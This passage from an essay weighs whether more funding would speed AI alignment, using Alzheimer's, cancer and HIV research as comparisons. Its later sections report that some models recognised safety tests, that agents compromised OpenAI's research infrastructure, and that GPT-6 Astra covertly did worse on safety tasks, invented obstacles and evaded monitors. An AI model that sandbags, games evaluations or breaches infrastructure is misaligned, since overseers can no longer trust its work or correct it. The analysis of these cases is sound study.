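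The FDA can approve a drug without knowing how it works, because a randomised trial shows whether patients do better. The agency got into trouble with aducanumab when it relied on a surrogate endpoint instead. Officials therefore seem able to recognise a real solution without a mature theory if they have a trustworthy test, so the obstacle Soares describes amounts to a claim that alignment has no such test.

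He gives two further reasons for pessimism. Understanding how AI models work would probably help people make them more powerful before it helped anyone align them. Even a good theory may also fail in conditions where nobody has tested it. Newton's mechanics is very accurate at everyday speeds, but an engineer who used it to aim a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light would miss the target.

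Soares's argument implies that extra money would help little, because officials couldn't direct it well, and that it could do harm by making AI more capable. He would rather the world stopped building more powerful AI and looked for another way forward.

*Manhattan project for aligned AI* gives a more hopeful view of a crash programme, provided it has dozens of leading scientists, a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and a fairly settled set of concepts and tools that gives the scientists a rough plan. In 1971, Sol Spiegelman raised the lack of such concepts and tools as a difficulty for the War on Cancer.

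Other writers doubt that alignment needs such a theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, came from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and predicts that progress in alignment will come the same way. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. The history of lithium and the smallpox vaccine partly supports these writers, but Cade and Jenner had quick tests they could trust, so their success doesn't answer Soares's argument. If developers can reliably tell whether a model is aligned, trial and error may be enough.

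### Alzheimer's disease as a warning about easy measurements

Alzheimer's disease comes up less often than cancer in arguments about alignment, and HIV vaccines hardly at all.

One LessWrong post uses amyloid plaques to illustrate Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measurement to become less reliable once people aim for it. Researchers bred mice that developed plaques and looked for drugs that removed them. They can measure plaque fairly precisely with a scan or dissection, but memory loss is hard to measure, especially in a mouse. The post argues that work on plaque therefore felt productive whether or not it brought a treatment closer.

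The post is about research in general and makes no claim about how much money a field should get. Readers who apply it to alignment have to add that AI developers also prefer what they can easily measure, a claim Wentworth makes when he discusses streetlighting. The post would then support, at most, the view that money adds little while a field aims at the wrong measurement.

Its claim that the latest approved antibody reduced amyloid but had no effect on cognitive decline is out of date. That was a fair suspicion about aducanumab, but lecanemab and donanemab slowed decline in later trials. Its account also fits most of the earlier failures poorly, because solanezumab and bapineuzumab removed little or no plaque in patients and so failed on the easy measurement too.

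The post advises scientists to notice when their work isn't building any real understanding. A reader tried this by spending some time on the Alzheimer's literature, and came away feeling that the deeper cause was failing mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The post's author replied that he was confident of this too. They may be right, but no drug has confirmed it, and Guth found that drugs aimed at metabolism had failed like all the others. A sense of understanding is therefore a poor substitute for ground truth, for amyloid's backers and critics alike.

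People who work on AI safety disagree about what went wrong with Alzheimer's research. If Schneider-Joseph is right about amyloid, the lesson for alignment is that a good theory wasn't enough, rather than that researchers all followed a bad one.

Some medical comparisons are not about funding. *The Prion Theory of Artificial Intelligence* describes how biologists rejected prions, proteins that spread disease by their shape alone, because they believed that an infection needed genetic material. It suggests that people who worry about AI make a similar mistake when they assume that the danger must be encoded somewhere specific in the system. In another discussion, a participant compared Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, to a man worried about ageing whose colleagues keep offering him radiotherapy for cancer. In that comparison, the treatments may well work, but they address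 a different problem from the one he is worried about.

### What carries over, and what may be harder

The medical problems and alignment do have several features in common.

| Feature | In medicine | In alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stand-ins for the real target | Mice with extra genes; antibody levels in a dish | Less capable AI models; behaviour during tests |
| Disputed theory | Whether amyloid is the main cause of Alzheimer's | Whether developers need to understand how a model works |
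| Pressure to show results | Grants, and money that companies have already invested | Grants, and competition between AI companies |
| No working example to copy | Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment | No system far more capable than people exists to learn from |

These similarities make it reasonable to expect false starts, but they are less useful for predicting how long those will last. Hepatitis C researchers also began with weak proxies, and they had a cure within about 25 years.

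The main reason to think alignment is harder is that people may not get to try again. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that any part of alignment would be impossible for human science with 100 years and unlimited attempts. He uses an example from AI to show that simple discoveries can come late. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid to pass signals between layers, though a much simpler one, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, works far better. Yudkowsky expects the first truly dangerous system to arrive before alignment researchers have found their equivalent of the simpler function.

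Repeated attempts matter a great deal even when each is unlikely to work. If every attempt has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

HIV vaccine developers have run ten efficacy trials and can run an eleventh. If Yudkowsky is right that alignment researchers get only one attempt, they would have to rely on the 10%. This supports the view that money doesn't guarantee success, but it also gives donors a reason to fund better preparation before the attempt.

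People who disagree with him mostly doubt that one failure would be final. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detecting problems matters more than preventing them. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* takes a middle position. Its guess is that 10–20% of the work is done, but it says nobody knows how difficult the rest is and calls for the field to grow more than twice as fast. If alignment turned out to be about as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, that would be a strong case for much more funding. Mary Lasker's campaign also compared cancer to Apollo, but this essay treats whether the comparison holds for alignment as an open question.

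Tumours and viruses also can't tell that they are in a clinical trial and behave differently until it ends. Tumours evolve resistance to drugs, but doctors can see the resistance in the patient. An AI model that can tell when it is being tested could pass every test its developers devise and then behave differently in use.

The most direct argument that money could do harm is that safety funding can speed up AI development. *What just happened* says that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and helped the three leading companies push towards human-level AI in the name of safety. This has no real parallel in the medical cases. Cancer research didn't make tumours more aggressive, so the War on Cancer can't show how large the effect might be. Judging whether the safety money did harm overall would require knowing how fast those companies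 would have moved without it, and how much less safe their systems would have been.

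## Whether faster experiments and AI researchers break the parallel

It takes about 18 months to find out whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease. An alignment researcher can often retrain a model, or alter its weights directly, and see the effect within hours or weeks. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. People who expect alignment to go better than the medical cases often rely on one or both of these differences.

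### Fast experiments on a stand-in

If only one idea in 100 works, trial and error can take centuries when each trial lasts four years, but with one-week experiments researchers would have a 50% chance of finding one that works within about 16 months.

AI developers also have better access to what they study. A doctor can't give a patient a drug and also see how the same patient would have done without it, which is why drug trials need so many people. A developer can copy a model, change one copy and give both the same test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that often recognised safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed the internal activity that went with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The earlier tests had slightly understated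 its misbehaviour, and the researchers could estimate by how much.

Quick experiments also let developers learn from failures. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, says "we can fail at it many times and still be OK".

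An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 fits this view, because the failure was serious but the company got another attempt. OpenAI discovered that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had compromised its research infrastructure. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published that September, describes how the company shut down part of its training system and brought it back with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

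Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, expects many methods to start failing once models are far more capable than people. The systems that worry them most do not exist yet, so every experiment uses a stand-in. Alzheimer's experiments on mice were also much faster than trials in patients, but that speed did not make mice a better stand-in for patients.

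Still, AI researchers can check their stand-ins in a way that drug developers working with mice can't. They can use this year's model as a stand-in for next year's, then see next year how well their results carried over. After several generations they would have a rough estimate of predictive validity, which Scannell and Bosley could seldom measure in medicine. The estimate would be useful for as long as models improved gradually, as Garriga-Alonso thinks they have so far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to be particularly likely when AI systems go from less powerful than people to more powerful. If he is right, results that carried over well between weaker models might be a poor guide to the first model past that point.

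### Partial tools in place of full understanding

For years Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain neural networks completely, by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, and partial tools were now urgently needed. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers who only read a model's output may catch fewer problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had described a similar shift a year earlier.

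One of the new tools translates a model's internal activity into text. At any moment that activity is a long list of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn the list into a description, and a second copy to turn the description back into the numbers. Training rewarded the copies when the reconstructed numbers matched the originals, so the description had to carry real information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the team used the tool to find cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although its output never mentioned one.

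A description of a model's internal activity is a measurement, closer to a surrogate endpoint in medicine than to a treatment, because developers expect it to predict how the model will behave later. The tools that produce these descriptions do not yet have the kind of record that would validate a surrogate endpoint. They differ from lithium and the smallpox vaccine, which worked before anyone could explain them, because those were treatments whose results doctors could see in their patients.

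Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings with independent methods. They also tested the tool on a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned, and AI agents that used the tool were better at working out what was wrong than agents without it. That is good evidence that the tool detects something real. But the researchers had planted the fault, much as Games's team gave its mice the gene that caused plaques, and a fault that arose by accident might look different.

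The descriptions may also be convincing without being accurate, since the training rewarded matching numbers and did not directly reward accurate or readable text. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn about this problem in older methods. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" in its brain using the standard statistics of the time. Several popular interpretability methods similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues propose testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, much as a trial tests a drug against a placebo. They wrote before Anthropic published its text-based tool, so it is unclear how well that tool would do on such tests.

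Anthropic already builds monitors from tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their results could still be a reason to look more closely, as a promising blood test might be for a doctor. The risk would be greater if a developer kept training a model until the monitor stopped raising alarms, because the training might remove only the signs of bad behaviour and not the behaviour itself. Similarly, semaglutide improved some biological markers of Alzheimer's without slowing the disease.

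Full understanding may also be closer than Lindsey's team thinks. Researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, the small unit networks are built from. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most of this to fixable flaws in early models and in the tools for studying them. In one early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, but 99–100% did after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, knowing what each neuron responds to is not the same as predicting what the whole network will do. Similarly, scientists had the complete genome of HIV by 1985 but still could not design a vaccine.

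### Mathematics, medicine and the quality of the check

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the proof was at first 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. No mathematician could have read the longer version, but the computer check was enough to show that it was correct.

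Cancer researchers have nothing like Lean. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published the essay *AI vs Cancer* in March 2026. She thinks AI speeds up parts of cancer research. But according to the institute, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and misaligned incentives hold the research back more than any lack of intelligence. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of the essay and writes in *F Cancer* that AI was supposed to transform cancer but so far has not.

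Both have long been sceptical of large promises about AI, but the medical cases support them on this point. A much more intelligent scientist might design a better antibody than donanemab, but would still have to wait years to learn whether it prevented Alzheimer's in healthy people, unless existing data were good enough to predict the answer.

Alignment experiments are much faster than medical ones, but alignment has no proof checker. This matters when AI systems can produce large numbers of ideas, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed alignment methods would work on a superhuman system, and a test passes every good method along with a few bad ones.

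| Methods proposed | Share of bad methods that pass | Good methods that pass | Bad methods that pass | Chance that a passing method works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 100 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Ten times as many proposals would produce more good methods, but a developer choosing among those that pass a test would be no more likely to pick a good one. A stricter test would greatly improve those odds. The proof checker Lean accepts almost no bad proofs, so mathematicians could benefit from a very large number of attempts.

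Some alignment work is closer to mathematics than this example suggests. When researchers plant a fault in a model, they can tell whether a tool has found it, and AI agents can try thousands of variations. Nobody has a comparable check on whether a system far more capable than people would behave well once people could no longer correct it. On that question alignment is closer to medicine, except that it has no equivalent of the final clinical trial.

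### What AI workers already do

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. In November, the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that in October agents had completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models.

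People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In September OpenAI said that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Its success rates up to July covered only tasks whose outcome it could establish, so they are least informative about research that is hard to check, which includes much of alignment.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that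 AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult as models improve. But the result contradicted some experts' expectations. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

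None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up alignment research. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the study, before METR reached any conclusion.

One OpenAI finding suggests that the benefit could be smaller for safety. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when the company presented it as capabilities research. An earlier model showed almost no gap.

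The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors or similar work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

A researcher who gets a poor result from such a model can't tell whether the idea was bad or the model gave up on it. Alzheimer's researchers had a similar problem with bapineuzumab, because the dose was too low to test the theory properly. OpenAI could measure its gap because the tasks had graded answers. A mathematician who doubts an AI system's proof can check it in Lean, but many alignment questions have no equivalent check.

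### Do AI workers shorten the sequence?

In the formula time = s + w/n, AI workers raise n, the number of workers. People disagree about whether they also shorten s, the time taken by steps that must happen in order. The table adds AI workers to the hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers used earlier.

| | Steps in order | Shared work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI workers | 15 years | 2 years | 17 years |
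| 3.1 AI workdays for each human workday | 15 years | 0.5 years | 15.5 years |
| The same, with the steps twice as fast | 7.5 years | 0.5 years | 8 years |

The calculation treats an agent's workday as equal to a person's, which OpenAI does not claim. Even on that assumption, the extra workers save only a year and a half unless the steps themselves get faster.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, uses similar reasoning in a 2026 LessWrong post about coding at Anthropic. If researchers spend half their time on other work that can't go any faster, even instant coding could at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. OpenAI also expects computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

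There are reasons to expect s to shrink more in alignment than in medicine. In HIV vaccine research, much of s is time spent waiting to see whether people become infected. Alignment researchers mostly wait for ideas, code and training runs, and AI systems can speed up at least the first two. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

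Some steps in alignment can't begin until a more capable model exists, because researchers need to test whether a method still works on it. AI systems doing research can produce that model sooner, but the danger then arrives sooner too. Suppose alignment needs 17 more years of research and dangerous systems are 15 years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the research needs 8.5 years but has only 7.5, so it still finishes a year late. Faster vaccine research did not make HIV spread faster, so the medical cases offer no guide to this problem.

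AI workers therefore improve the odds only if they speed up alignment more than capabilities. OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would give alignment researchers more time even if their own work got no faster.

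### How hard people think the remaining work is

The Alignment Forum essay that put alignment at 10–20% complete also estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, that Apollo and the rocketry before it took about 3.5 million, and that alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000. These numbers are very rough, since the author mostly got them by asking AI models. The author suspects alignment is harder than steam engines but easier than Apollo.

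If alignment did need as much work as Apollo, a million capable AI workers could in principle supply 3.5 million person-years in three and a half years. The essay predicts that people would still have to provide ideas and supervise and check the work, and safety research needs a lot of checking. Human checking could then become the largest part of s.

The essay uses P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, as its example of a problem where money can't easily speed up progress. Few people are qualified to work on it. The essay mentions a related question about the permanent and the determinant, two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers, as a possible way to approach it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that answered this related question and thereby settled an algebraic version of P versus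 NP, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). P versus NP itself was still open in early December. AI labour can evidently make progress where hiring more people would have been difficult, although here too a computer could check the answer.

Optimists and pessimists about alignment can both conclude that more money would add little. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Garriga-Alonso saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. On the pessimistic side, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond what Anthropic's approaches can solve.

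Extra funding matters most if the truth lies between these views. Greenblatt thinks it does. He told Transformer that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and has written that political will for international coordination, along with heavy investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible, but doubts that companies will build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standard people accept for nuclear reactors.
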